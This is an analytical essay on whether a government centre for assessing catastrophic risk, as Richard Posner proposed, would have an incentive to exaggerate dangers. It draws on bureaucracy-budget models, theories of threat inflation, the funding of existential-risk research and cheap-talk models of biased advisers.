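# Government centres for assessing catastrophic risk, and their incentive to find it

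## Posner's proposed centre and the objection to it

A catastrophic risk is a chance of an event that would end civilisation or set it back severely, with human extinction as the extreme case. Large asteroid strikes and engineered pandemics are standard examples. Such events are very rare or have never happened, so nobody can estimate their frequency from past records the way insurers do for house fires. A government that wants to prepare has to rely on somebody's judgement of how likely the event is and how bad it would be. It can give that job to a permanent public office. The office would depend on public money, and large dangers justify a budget more easily than small ones, so it is fair to ask how far to trust its findings.

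Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge in Chicago and a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, proposed a government centre for assessing catastrophic risk in his book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). The blogger Peter McCluskey observed in a review titled *Catastrophe* (2005) that the centre would have a motive to persuade people of risks. He meant this as something closer to praise than to an objection, because of Posner's account of why governments prepare so badly.

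### Why governments neglect catastrophes

Posner sorted catastrophic risks by origin and studied one of each kind closely: asteroids (nature), a particle-accelerator accident (science), abrupt global warming (a by-product of ordinary economic life) and bioterrorism (malice). In *The Big One*, Edward Parson (2007) summarised the argument as four claims: these risks are likely enough to deserve serious study; they get less attention than their severity warrants; cost-benefit analysis can handle them even when the probabilities are little better than guesses; and the analysis shows that governments should do substantially more. Parson found the book hasty and its common framework so rough that it was nearly useless, but he thought the case for more attention was persuasive.

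Posner set out the causes of neglect most compactly in a later chapter, "Public policy towards catastrophe", in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening in any given year, the chance over ten years is just under 10%, so a politician who skips the precautions will very probably leave office before it happens. Officials also have many matters to attend to, and they ignore whatever falls below a fairly high threshold of attention. Where a danger crosses borders, small and poor countries wait for the rich ones to pay, and the rich ones hold back to avoid rewarding them for waiting. Some poor countries have governments too weak or corrupt to take even cheap precautions, and well-run poor countries still spend less per head on safety than rich ones.

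Voters do little to correct any of this. In a Project Syndicate article, *coping with catastrophic risks*, Posner added that people everywhere have trouble with low probabilities and tend to dismiss them, which weakens support for spending on precautions. He gives another reason in the book, which Michael Stone (2005) quotes in *Anti-Prognostication*: "After enough false prophecies of doom, people stop paying attention." Posner's example was the astronomer Carl Sagan, who said on television in 1991 that oil fires in the Gulf War would have effects like those of the 1815 Tambora eruption, which caused a year without a summer and failed harvests on two continents.

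Posner used the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, which struck just after the book appeared, as an example. If a wave like that comes once a century and kills 250,000 people, it causes an average of 2,500 deaths a year. Sirens, telephone alerts and some teaching about the signs of a coming wave would have saved many lives at modest cost. The flooding of New Orleans in 2005 was a different sort of failure, because the Army Corps of Engineers had already estimated the risk. It had put the yearly probability of such a flood at 0.33%, which comes to almost 10% over thirty years. Posner thought that stronger levees might have prevented the flood and that a better evacuation plan would have cut the losses cheaply.

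### The inverse cost-benefit rule

Posner wanted a way to show neglect in numbers even when nobody knows the probability of the disaster. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis multiplies the probability *P* of a loss by its size *L* to get the expected cost, *C* = *PL*. Posner instead used government spending on prevention as *C* and divided it by *L* to get the probability at which the spending would equal the expected loss. A government that spends $1 billion to avert a $100 billion disaster is acting as if the probability were 1 in 100. If independent estimates are far higher, it is probably spending too little.

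To calculate *L*, Posner needed a price for a life. Economists infer one from behaviour: someone who will pay $70 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death values their life at $7 million. Posner lowered this to $2 million for an asteroid strike that might hit anyone in the world. An asteroid about two kilometres across could kill 1.5 billion people, which makes the loss $3 quadrillion. NASA was spending $3.9 million a year on cataloguing dangerous asteroids. Dividing that spending by the loss gives odds of 1 in 769 million a year, which Parson rounds to 1 in 800 million. A British task force had put the actual odds at 1 in 250,000. On that estimate the expected loss is $12 billion a year, roughly 3,000 times the spending.

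The same division for other disasters gives much less uniform results.

| Event | Yearly US spending | Loss | Implied yearly odds | Separate estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid kills 1.5 billion | $3.9 million | $3 quadrillion | 1 in 769 million | 1 in 250,000 a year |
| Asteroid ends humanity | $3.9 million | $600 trillion | about 1 in 150 million | 1 in 50 to 100 million a year |
| Bioterrorist attack kills 100 million Americans | $2 billion | $1 quadrillion | 1 in 500,000 | Parson's guess: 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 a year |
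| Abrupt global warming | $1.7 billion | $66.6 trillion | 1 in 39,000 | Parson: 0.1% to several per cent over the century |

Posner puts a lower cost on the extinction of humanity than on the death of a quarter of it because he cut the value of a life to $50,000 for any risk smaller than one in a million, arguing that people care very little about very small chances. Parson found none of his arguments for the cut remotely persuasive. NASA's spending on the largest asteroids looks about right with the cut but far too small without it. For warming, Posner's book gives implied odds of 1 in 388,000, but Parson caught an arithmetic error of a factor of ten. After Parson corrected it, added government spending on energy technology and moved the disaster a few decades into the future, the implied odds came to about 1 in 10,000, and present spending might be about right or too low by a factor of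 ten.

Parson's main criticism is that the rule compares totals, while the right amount to spend depends on how much the next dollar would reduce the expected loss. Let *E* be spending, and suppose that spending lowers the probability according to *P* = *k*/*E*^*a*, where *k* is a constant and 1% more spending lowers the probability by about *a*%. The right budget minimizes the sum of spending and expected loss, *E* + *PL*. Setting the derivative to zero gives *E*/*L* = *aP*, so Posner's ratio equals the true probability only when *a* is 1. If spending has little effect, so that *a* is 0.1, the right budget is a tenth of what the rule suggests. If nothing can be done about a danger, the right budget is zero, however severe the danger is.

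Posner knew this, and in the 2008 chapter he called a mismatch "just a clue". In his example, a disaster has an expected cost of $10 billion, and the first $1 billion spent on precautions reduces that to $500 million. A second billion could then save at most $500 million, so it would be a bad investment, even though there would still be a large shortfall under the rule.

On Parson's own formula, this weakens the asteroid case only slightly. For $3.9 million to have been the right budget, *a* would have to be about 1/3,000, which means that doubling the budget would have lowered the risk by roughly one part in 4,400. It is hard to believe that the money had so little effect. However, NASA's money paid for finding asteroids, which would save lives only if somebody could also deflect them, and Parson noted that nobody was then spending anything on deflection.

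After hearing Posner speak in Washington, a reporter for Reason complained in *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?* that he counted only direct spending. The reporter guessed that if the government's bioterrorism budget also included a share of intelligence work, military action and medical research, the implied odds would rise to somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. The complaint is fair in principle, but against a $1 quadrillion loss those odds imply spending of between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year, which seems a lot to attribute to preventing one kind of attack. The same report has Posner putting the odds of the asteroid strike that kills 1.5 billion at between 1 in 50 million and 1 in 100 million. Parson gives that range for the ten-kilometre asteroid that would kill nearly everyone, so Posner or the reporter may have mixed up the two events. With those odds, the shortfall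 drops from a factor of 3,000 to a factor of about ten.

The staff of a public office using such a rule would choose which version of the disaster to price, what a life is worth and which spending to count. Honest people could make each of these choices differently, so an office that wanted to find neglect could usually do so without making up any numbers.

### What the centre would do

In the book's policy chapter, *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*, Posner wrote that society cannot leave the necessary measures to scientists, and that lawyers and social scientists have a crucial part which they were mostly failing to play. His remedies included a court with scientifically trained judges, an international environmental agency under the United Nations and an international agency to police biological weapons research. Stone notes that Posner offered his policies as hypotheticals for discussion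 and did not press for immediate action.

The centre was one of these remedies, and its readers have described it differently. McCluskey calls it a "center for catastrophic-risk assessment and response", which would give it both jobs. The Environmental Law Institute's *The Ultimate Eco-Catastrophe* (2020) describes a permanent advisory body of experts who would inform public debate. *Posner's Catastrophes, and Ours* (2006), a review from the libertarian Mises Institute, describes a federal agency, staffed by bureaucrats, that would do a cost-benefit analysis of each risky scientific project. These may not all be descriptions of the same body, but the differences matter because an adviser with no budget for countermeasures has less to gain from a frightening report than an agency that would spend the money itself.

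Estimating a risk, warning about it and responding to it are separate acts. Estimating means saying how likely an event is and how severe it would be, and an organisation with that job is an assessing body. Warning means telling people that the danger is high enough to act on. It requires a warning threshold, the probability above which the body issues a warning. Two offices can agree that the chance of a flood is 0.33% a year and disagree about whether to warn people. A warning of an event that does not happen is a false alarm, and an event that happens without a warning is a missed warning. Responding means spending money or using legal powers to reduce the danger, and an organisation that does this is a responding body. In New Orleans, the Corps of Engineers had estimated the risk, but the response was still poor.

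Posner combined two of these acts. In a passage Stone quotes, he says the function of threat assessment is partly to rank threats by expected cost and partly "to fix a cutoff point below which threats will be disregarded". Unlike ranking, which is a matter of estimates, setting a cutoff is a judgement about what deserves attention, and a mistake there can hide a danger altogether. Posner put comets below his cutoff because only about 1% as many comets as asteroids come close enough to threaten the earth. In reply, Stone cites the astronomer W. M. Napier and colleagues, who argued in 2004 that many comets are too dark for existing surveys to detect and may be a major part of the impact hazard. An assessing body can therefore err by dismissing threats as well as by exaggerating them.

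There is a decent argument for having one centre assess all the dangers together. Martin and Pindyck (2015) showed in *Averting Catastrophes* that when a society faces several catastrophes, averting all of them may not be worth the cost, even if averting each one alone would be. Separate agencies could therefore each make a sound case for averting their own danger, yet together recommend too much. A single centre could compare the dangers, though it would have the same interest as the separate agencies in a large total.

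### McCluskey's remark

McCluskey, who describes himself as a somewhat libertarian stock market speculator, liked the book's main argument but complained that Posner's solutions did little to fix the bad incentives behind the neglect. He thought the centre came closest, because its survival would depend on the public taking such dangers seriously, so it would "presumably" have a reason to persuade people of them. He was reasoning about how such an office would behave and offered no example of one that had behaved that way. His own preference was for prediction markets, in which people bet on future events.

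A public body is captured when its work serves some interest, its own or an outsider's, at the expense of its stated purpose. Threat inflation is presenting a danger as greater than the evidence warrants, with or without lying. A centre that exaggerated the danger from asteroids to protect its budget would be inflating a threat, and its own staff would have captured it. A captured body can also understate dangers. McCluskey worried that Posner's science court would favour policies that suited researchers, and he pointed to the specialist American court for patent appeals, which, on his reading of Jaffe and Lerner's *Innovation and Its Discontents*, special interests had come to dominate. Much depends on who the sponsor is, meaning the minister, president or legislature that funds the body and can appoint or dismiss its head.

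It is also not obvious that wanting money makes experts alarmist. Posner accepted the charge that climate scientists exaggerate global warming to win research funds. Parson called this nonsense. Climate activists want money for clean energy and adaptation, and in a limited budget that money would probably come at the expense of climate science. A researcher who cared only about grants would do better to say that the risks remain uncertain and need more study. Parson may be too quick to rule out the motive, since alarm can enlarge the whole budget, but he is right that one has to ask what the money would buy. A centre that both assessed risks and responded to them could win funds for countermeasures by finding danger, while a centre that only assessed them might gain more by reporting uncertainty.

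Even if McCluskey was right about the motive, the office might be useful without being fair-minded, as a defence lawyer is. Nearly every pressure on Posner's list leads officials to do too little, and an office with an incentive to find catastrophic risk would push the other way. This argument works well enough for the smaller asteroid. The government was spending about 3,000 times less than the expected loss, so an office that overstated the odds tenfold would hardly have led it to overspend, even though the office would be asking for more than the evidence supports. For abrupt warming, Parson's corrected figures are consistent with spending that was already about right, so the same exaggeration could waste a great deal of money. The office would first need an honest estimate to know which case it was in.

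Exaggeration also might not sway the politicians who neglect these risks. In Posner's account, they ignore disasters because they expect to be out of office when one comes, and doubling the estimated probability would change that only a little. The Corps of Engineers might have doubled its figure for New Orleans and still got no better levees. And if the public stops listening after enough false prophecies, as Posner believed, an office that inflates threats would lose the attention it was set up to win.

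The Mises Institute's reviewer opposed any such office. The reviewer wrote that politics would surely corrupt the analysis, and that Posner was frightening readers into accepting a larger state, when states had killed at least 170 million of their own people in the twentieth century. The reviewer thought private donors might well pay for asteroid defence. That is possible, but everyone on earth would benefit whether or not they had paid, which is the usual reason such projects are short of money. The claim about corruption is mostly assertion. The reviewer assumes that a government will exaggerate dangers to gain power, but the review's leading example is a particle accelerator that the Department of Energy owns, and a government would have an interest in finding no danger there.

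The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked a harder question in *Thinking about the indeterminate* (2005). If nobody knows how big these risks are, how can anyone know that governments are doing too little about some and too much about others? He called this the weakest link in Posner's main argument and thought Posner had passed over it rather quickly. The inverse rule does not resolve this, because it gives only the probability that present spending implies, and judging that spending too low requires a separate estimate of the probability. Such an estimate is possible for asteroids, because astronomers can count the objects in orbit and geologists can study old craters. Parson regarded asteroids as the only one of Posner's four risks whose odds anyone could estimate objectively. For bioterrorism, Posner could say only that 1 in 500,000 "seems too low", and the top of the range Parson guessed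 is a hundred times the bottom. A centre that reported the top of that range every year could be exaggerating a hundredfold, and its critics would have no figures to prove it.

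## Budgets: when finding a risk pays the agency

McCluskey did not explain how wanting money would lead to a distorted report. Economists have studied the general problem since the 1960s, and most start from the model in William Niskanen's *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968), which assumes that the head of a public bureau tries to get the largest possible budget. An official might want salary, perks, reputation, power or patronage, and Niskanen argued that all of these grow with the budget. Officials who cared only about the public good would also want a large budget, because they would need it to change anything.

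### Niskanen's bureau

A shop sells by the unit, so its customers stop buying when the next unit is worth less to them than its price. A bureau instead offers its sponsor a year's output for a year's budget, as a single package. The head of the bureau knows the lowest cost of doing the work, but the sponsor does not. The sponsor will accept any package worth at least what it costs, so the head can keep enlarging the package until the sponsor gains nothing from it.

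Suppose an output *Q* is worth *aQ* − *bQ*² to the sponsor and costs at least *cQ* + *dQ*² to produce. Output is best when another unit would add as much cost as value. At that point *a* − 2*bQ* = *c* + 2*dQ*, so *Q* = (*a* − *c*)/2(*b* + *d*). The bureau instead expands until total cost equals total value. Then *aQ* − *bQ*² = *cQ* + *dQ*², so *Q* = (*a* − *c*)/(*b* + *d*), which is twice the best output.

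In Niskanen's example, *a* is 200, *b* is 0.5, *c* is 75 and *d* is 0.125. The best output is 100 units, which are worth 15,000 and cost 8,750, so the public is better off by 6,250. The bureau produces 200 units, which are worth 20,000 and cost 20,000, so the gain disappears. An auditor looking for waste would find none, because the bureau makes too many units but makes each one as cheaply as possible. In a milder version, the bureau's growth raises the price it pays all its suppliers, and it overproduces by two-thirds.

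Output also has a ceiling, *a*/2*b*, beyond which extra output is worth nothing. If production is cheap enough, the bureau reaches the ceiling while its costs are still below its budget. Niskanen called the difference "fat". An assessing body could easily be in this position, because reports cost very little compared with the disasters they describe. Its budget would then depend only on how much the sponsor values the work, so the way to get more money is to raise *a*. If *a* rises by a tenth in the example, to 220, the budget rises by 21% to 24,200, of which 1,650 is fat. For this reason, Niskanen expected officials to spend a significant part of their time on promotion. He also expected them to appeal to a public "need" or a military "requirement" that the country must meet whatever the cost, and it is easy to make that kind of appeal about human extinction.

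It is not obvious what "output" means for an office that produces findings. If it means reports, the model implies too many of them, on too many hazards, which would waste money but not mislead anyone. The charge against Posner's centre is that its findings would change *a*. If the staff report that asteroids are more dangerous than people thought, then telescopes, deflection research and next year's report all become worth more to the sponsor. Niskanen's sponsor knew what the output was worth and was ignorant only of the bureau's costs. In the strongest version of McCluskey's point, the sponsor of a risk centre would have to ask the centre about both.

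Niskanen thought competition between bureaus would keep them relatively efficient, and he complained that reformers were always merging bureaus with similar work. A single centre for all catastrophic risks would be such a merger. It could compare dangers, as Martin and Pindyck's argument requires, but the sponsor would have no rival office to ask for a second estimate.

### How the model has held up

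In an early criticism, *Toward a general theory of managerial discretion*, Migué and Bélanger (1974) pointed out that if a bureau spends its whole budget on output at the lowest possible cost, its head has nothing left for the perquisites that were supposed to motivate him to seek a bigger budget. The economist David Friedman makes the same point in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets* with two imaginary officials. Abe has $10 million but must spend $9.9 million of it on paper for tax forms, while Bernie has $1 million and no duties. Most people would rather be Bernie. According to *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013), a post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, Niskanen drew on Migué and Bélanger's criticism when he revised the model in 1975. In the new version, officials care about their "discretionary budget", the difference between what the sponsor pays and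 the minimum cost of the work.

The revision weakens the prediction of overproduction much more than it weakens the charge of threat inflation. An official who wants slack has no reason to write more reports, but still gains if the sponsor thinks the reports are more important.

Patrick Dunleavy's objection goes further. His *Bureaucrats, Budgets and the Growth of the State* (1985) rebuilt the model around individual officials, who disagree with each other and have other ways to get what they want. He separated a bureau's core budget, which pays for its own staff and running costs, from its programme budget, which includes money it passes on to others. A larger programme brings senior officials more work and scrutiny but often little extra pay. They prefer interesting policy work close to ministers, so they try to turn their bureau into a small policy unit and push routine work to other bodies.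 Dunleavy called this bureau-shaping.

An advisory centre on catastrophic risk is already close to the kind of office that officials want in Dunleavy's account. Its head might care more about access to the president than about another fifty staff. Wanting access could still be a reason to raise the alarm, since presidents see people who bring urgent news, but an adviser who brings too much of it may lose that access. Dunleavy also thought officials were most likely to seek bigger budgets where the core budget makes up most of the total, as it would in an office of analysts. A response agency that mainly gave out grants would have less to gain from growth in his account than in Niskanen's.

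Most tests have gone against Niskanen's theory. *Budget Maximizing Governmental Agencies* (1981), which reported the first direct tests, derived two predictions from the theory, about the demand for public services and for public employees, and found that existing research supported neither. Blais and Dion (1991) collected appraisals of the theory in *The Budget-maximizing bureaucrat*, with chapters on how officials vote, how they manage cuts and whether an American model fits Europe. Wanting a larger budget is different from asking for one or getting one. *Altruism, accountability, and transparency* (2006), a study of the heads of American state agencies, concluded that most tests had shown the model's "limited validity". In *From Maximizing to Minimizing*, also on state officials, Arapis and Bowling (2020) complained that researchers kept studying budget-maximising despite evidence that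 officials' behaviour is much more varied.

Senior federal officials do not seem especially keen on spending either. Government Executive (2002) reported a 1996 survey by Julie Dolan. About 47% of the public wanted more spending on Social Security, against fewer than 10% of senior executives. The executives were keener than the public on spending for only two of fifteen programmes, the environment and foreign aid. Survey answers don't commit officials to anything, however, and one who favours thrift may still ask for more money in the next budget round.

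The record of what bureaus did is better evidence. Dollery and Hamburger (1995), in *The Dunleavy and Niskanen Models of Bureaucracy*, compared Australia's federal bureaus in 1982–83 and 1991–92. Most bureaus should have grown if Niskanen was right, and small policy units should have multiplied if Dunleavy was. The number of bureaus rose from 142 to 163 while total staff fell from about 248,000 to 230,000. Governments closed 46 bureaus and created 67, and only 15 of the new ones clearly fitted Dunleavy's pattern. Among the bureaus that lasted the whole decade, leaving out the ten largest and ten smallest, average staff rose by 17%, from 317 to 371. This gives Niskanen some support, although the surviving bureaus may be a favourable sample. The share of core spending in a bureau's budget did not predict its growth.

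Dollery and Hamburger thought the pattern fitted the wishes of the Labor governments of the time better than it fitted either theory. Staff in social services grew by 35%, while staff in defence, intelligence and foreign affairs fell by 19%. Miller and Moe had reached a similar conclusion by theory. In their model of bargaining between a bureau and a legislature, budget-maximising officials do not necessarily overproduce, and much depends on how the legislature oversees them. For example, a committee can hide how much it would pay, which makes it harder for a bureau to ask for exactly that much. Hiding this works less well against a risk centre, because the centre would have supplied the committee's estimate of what protection is worth. Niskanen (1996) later described the approach of his original book as clearly incomplete.

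So officials probably want money, but they may not get it by expanding whatever they do. If the Australian pattern is typical, a centre grows when its work suits the government of the day. Its head would then have an incentive to find dangers the government already wants to act on, and to say less about others.

### Benjamin Friedman on threat inflation

The political scientist Benjamin Friedman addresses exaggerated danger more directly in a chapter for the Cato Institute, which tries to explain why American leaders keep overstating threats to national security. His explanation relies less on budgets than Niskanen's and more on what the public can know.

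Friedman begins by arguing that learning the truth about a foreign danger would take most voters more effort than the knowledge is worth to them, so they don't try. Few organisations can afford to track foreign missiles, and even people who live in Waziristan have trouble finding out what the terrorists there are doing. Most of what the public hears therefore comes from the government or from analysts with ties to it.

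Friedman argues that military spending costs each taxpayer a little, through taxes or debt, but matters a great deal to the armed services, their contractors and the districts with military bases. Those groups organise, hire experts and supply the arguments, and hardly anyone else has enough at stake to answer them. He takes this from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that small groups with a lot to gain organise more easily than large groups in which each member gains a little.

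People rise in an agency by being good at its main job, and those who reach the top want the job to continue. If the danger the job was meant to address fades, they look for another that calls for the same skills. A separate Cato Institute paper on threat inflation quotes Colin Powell, a former head of the American armed forces, on the end of the Cold War: "We lost our best enemy at that time." Presidents have too little time to fight the agencies over every budget, so they compromise and then defend the compromise with the agencies' own arguments.

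These people can mislead without lying. Friedman's example is a skier on a beginners' slope in New Hampshire who hears about avalanches burying people in the Canadian Rockies. The stories are true, but they leave out how unlikely an avalanche is in New Hampshire. Friedman admits that it can be hard to tell a misleading story like this from a prudent warning, especially when the speaker's job is to warn people.

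The information step fits catastrophic risk even better than it fits foreign policy, because hardly anyone outside a few specialities can judge the odds of an engineered pandemic. The other steps fit an advisory centre less well, because it would have no bases and few contractors. Friedman expects less threat inflation from small agencies than from large, unified ones like the Air Force, and less from agencies with several missions. The Coast Guard, for instance, might hesitate to play up terrorism if counterterrorism would take it away from patrolling harbours. Staff who covered many hazards could also admit that one was minor without losing their jobs. But if the centre bought vaccines or built telescopes, suppliers and legislators would soon depend on it.

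Under Friedman's theory, whether a government exaggerates a danger depends on who would gain and who would pay if it acted. His four cases correspond roughly to the risks Posner studied.

| Who gains from action | Who pays | Friedman's prediction | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few, a lot | Everyone, a little | Expensive, aggressive policy | Biodefence contracts |
| Everyone, a little | A few, a lot | Little response | Closing a particle accelerator |
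| A few, a lot | A few others, a lot | Controversy and a balanced response | Replacing fossil fuels |
| Everyone, a little | Everyone, a little | Indifference | Searching for asteroids |

The spending figures in Posner's book are consistent with this. The government spent about 500 times as much on bioterrorism as on finding asteroids. But bioterrorism may also have been the more urgent problem, as Parson's guesses about the odds suggest. Climate change is a better test, because action would hurt a large industry. Parson reports that in Posner's informal survey of the scientific literature, papers with the consensus view outnumbered even mildly sceptical ones by 53 to 2, while popular and political outlets gave the impression of serious doubt. One would expect this difference if people with a lot to lose were contesting the danger.

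A centre's incentive to exaggerate a risk can depend more on the remedy than on the hazard. If the government responds to the threat of engineered pandemics by stockpiling vaccines, manufacturers gain and taxpayers each pay a little, so the theory predicts exaggeration. Restricting laboratory research would instead burden the researchers, who are also the people the government would ask about the risk, so a centre whose experts came from those laboratories could well understate it. The charge that a risk centre must inflate risks therefore holds only where the expected response would not burden any particular group very much.

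Friedman also expects bodies whose mission is accuracy to inflate threats less. He thinks the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) judges threats better than the armed services' own intelligence branches do, because it exists to provide accurate intelligence. It still leans towards the services' view, and he gives three reasons: military analysts may persuade it, its leaders may not want to take an isolated position, and it works for presidents whom the services have already influenced.

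The run-up to the Iraq war fits part of this. Vice President Dick Cheney said on television in December 2001 that a report of a meeting in Prague between a September 11 hijacker and Iraqi intelligence had been "pretty well confirmed". According to the Cato Institute paper, the CIA had concluded there was no such meeting. The paper also says that the Defense Intelligence Agency had information disputing the claim that al-Qaeda trained hijackers at a camp in Iraq, and that somebody suppressed it. On Friedman's theory, the Defense Intelligence Agency should have exaggerated the threat, because it is a military body. In these two cases the pressure seems to have come mainly from political leaders who had already decided on a war, rather than from the agencies' budgets. A body whose mission is accuracy may produce a sound estimate and then lose control of what its sponsor says about it.

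The Cato Institute is a libertarian think tank that favours a restrained foreign policy, so a theory that security agencies habitually exaggerate is convenient for it. Friedman says that defence analysts' views reflect their inclinations, their funding and their hopes of a job, and at least the first two could apply to analysts at Cato. Most of his examples are also cases in which he already believes the danger was small. The theory may still be right, but it needs an independent measure of how large the danger was.

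In the Cato paper, John Mueller and Mark Stewart calculated that the extra $75 billion a year spent on homeland security after 2001 would be justified only if it prevented 300 attacks a year like the Boston Marathon bombing, at a cost of about $250 million each. Their method is close to Posner's division of spending by loss, but they use it to show that a government spends too much. The result depends heavily on the choice of attack. If the spending prevented attacks a thousand times as costly, preventing one every three years or so would be enough. Critics of alarm can choose a disaster that suits their argument just as easily as the staff of a risk centre can.

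### Whether danger or uncertainty pays better

Parson thought that pleading uncertainty was the better way to win research money, and he pointed out that it was the contrarians, who deny that climate change is serious, who did this, and not the scientists they accused. By his figures, the American government was spending about $2 billion a year on climate science and $3 billion on technology. If alarm doubled the total to $10 billion, scientists would get more money than before as long as they received more than a fifth of it. Worry about warming is presumably part of the reason there was $5 billion to share. Parson's argument therefore applies better to an established field with a settled budget than to a new one that still has to persuade governments to care.

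How far it carries over to a permanent centre depends on what the centre is paid to produce. If Posner's $1 billion precaution would entirely prevent a $100 billion loss, it is worth buying when the probability of the loss is above 1 in 100. If the centre is confident that the probability is 1 in 10,000, the government can ignore the danger. If the centre is confident that it is 1 in 10, the government should buy the precaution. In either case, the government has little reason to pay for more study. But if the centre says that the probability is somewhere between those two figures, another study might change the decision and is worth paying for.

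A centre that only assesses risks therefore gains most from a wide range with the cutoff inside it, so Parson's reply largely holds for it. The reply mostly fails for a centre that also responds to risks, because that centre gains most from the highest figure that anyone will believe.

Pleading uncertainty can also exaggerate a risk, though. If a range runs up to 1 in 10, a newspaper is likely to report that frightening upper figure. An assessing body that never ruled anything out could keep a hazard on the list for decades without ever stating a probability that was too high. It would be doing what Friedman describes in the skiing example, except that it would have included the missing probability somewhere in the report.

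A scientist who relies on grants and has spent fifteen years on one hazard has few other options if it turns out to be harmless. A permanent centre can move its staff to another hazard, so it should find it easier to stop work on a hazard that proves harmless. But if it has a separate unit for each hazard, each unit faces the same problem as the scientist. If a centre reports every year that more research is needed, its sponsor may also eventually ask what the earlier research found.

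### A field with few funders

Private institutes already study the risks that Posner's centre would cover, and their money comes from a few people. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) criticises this as part of a wider critique of the academic study of existential risk, which covers human extinction and other permanent losses of humanity's future. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute its first $10 million. Jaan Tallinn, who made his fortune in technology, helped found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded by a Facebook fortune, had given the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford more than $14 million. By December 2021 it had also given $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, not all of them existential.

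Cremer and Kemp complain that donors and leading researchers share an unusual outlook, not that anyone invents dangers to get grants. They call this outlook the techno-utopian approach. On this view, a technologically advanced future could contain enormous numbers of happy beings, perhaps no longer human, and losing that future would be the worst thing that could happen. Under the best-known definition of existential catastrophe, a humanity that lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without much new technology would have suffered one, though most people probably would not agree. Such a definition can make a danger seem larger even if nobody misjudges a probability. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe, and Cremer and Kemp note that journalists repeatedly reported this as the chance of extinction, which is a narrower event.

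Cremer and Kemp also noticed that researchers in the field were willing to propose stopping dangerous biological experiments, while Ord, who considered AI the largest risk, recommended research on making it safe rather than delaying it. They suspect this is because AI is central to the future these researchers hope for. Friedman's theory suggests another explanation, since a halt would have imposed concentrated costs on the industry in which many of the donors made their money. Both explanations became less convincing in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, which Musk's money had launched, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

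Cremer and Kemp anticipate the reply that these are scholars exploring ideas, not officials making decisions. Their answer, which seems fair, is that the field seeks influence and has gained it. They cite a report by the United Nations Secretary-General that mentions existential risks and a British think tank that passes the researchers' advice to ministers. A better reply is that the donors may have paid for this research because governments would not, as one would expect from Posner's account of neglect. Shared beliefs can also explain the pattern without any distortion, because people who already think a danger is serious are the most likely to fund work on it and to do it. The field has also tolerated some dissent, since Cremer worked at the Oxford institute and Kemp at the Cambridge one when they wrote their paper.

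Public money would make the field less dependent on a few rich people, and a legislature represents more of the population than they do. But public funding would not necessarily change who does the work. Friedman observes that people who choose to study weapons tend to believe in using them, and scholars of development tend to believe in foreign aid. A new government centre would have to recruit many of its first experts from the existing institutes, and people who choose to study human extinction are probably more worried about it than most people are.

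## What a decision-maker can learn from a biased adviser

A minister who set up a risk centre would probably guess that its staff leaned towards alarm, whether because of their budgets or because worried people had applied for the jobs, and could read their reports with that in mind. Economists have worked out how much the minister can learn from such reports, and a lot depends on whether anyone can check them.

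### Claims that nobody can check

A statement is cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard model. An adviser knows something a decision-maker needs to know, but the two want somewhat different decisions. The adviser says whatever will lead to the decision he prefers, and the decision-maker allows for this. Crawford and Sobel proved that the adviser then reveals only a rough range in which the truth lies.

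Suppose an agency knows how serious a danger is on a scale from 0 to 1, and its sponsor considers every level equally likely. The sponsor wants a response that matches the danger, so a danger of 0.40 calls for a response of 0.40. The agency always wants a response 0.05 higher. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the actual response and the one it wants.

Suppose an agency wants its sponsor to respond as if a danger were 0.05 higher than it is. If the sponsor believed exact figures, the agency would report a danger of 0.40 as 0.45. If the sponsor realised this and subtracted 0.05, the agency would report 0.50, and so on. Rough categories can stop this escalation. Suppose the agency can report only "low", "medium" or "high", and the sponsor responds with the midpoint of the range that each word covers. Moving up a category would usually raise the response more than the agency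 wants, so the agency does better by telling the truth.

This also determines where the categories begin and end. At the boundary between two categories, the agency must be indifferent between reporting one or the other, so the response it wants there must lie halfway between the midpoints of the two ranges. Each range must therefore be wider than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.2 in this case. Three ranges of width *w*, *w* + 0.2 and *w* + 0.4 must add up to 1, so *w* is 0.13. "Low" covers 0 to 0.13, "medium" covers 0.13 to 0.47 and "high" covers 0.47 to 1. A fourth category would not fit, because the extra widths alone would add up to 1.2. At a bias of 0.25, a second category would not fit either, and the sponsor would learn nothing.

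The table gives the most informative outcome for several biases. The errors are root mean squares, and the last column gives the error if the sponsor let the agency choose the response.

| Agency's bias | Possible reports | Boundaries | Sponsor's error | Error if the agency decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
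| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 1 | none | 0.29 | 0.25 |

At a bias of 0.05, the sponsor's three responses are 0.07, 0.30 and 0.73. Weighted by how often each occurs, they average 0.50, the same as the average danger, so the agency's bias doesn't make the sponsor overreact on average. The sponsor does lose detail, mostly at the top of the scale. Dangers of 0.48 and 0.98 both get a response of 0.73, which is far too strong for the first and far too weak for the second. A report of "low" is quite precise, and the sponsor can rely on it even from an agency known for raising the alarm.

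If everyone knows that the centre has a motive to persuade people of risks, the government may not overspend as McCluskey worries it will, but the centre will struggle to get an extreme danger treated as extreme. The agency loses from this too. If it could commit to reporting exact figures honestly, the response would always be within 0.05 of what it wanted. Crawford and Sobel showed that, before the agency learns the facts, both sides prefer the outcome with the most categories. They may not reach it, because a sponsor who ignores every report gives the agency no reason to say anything meaningful.

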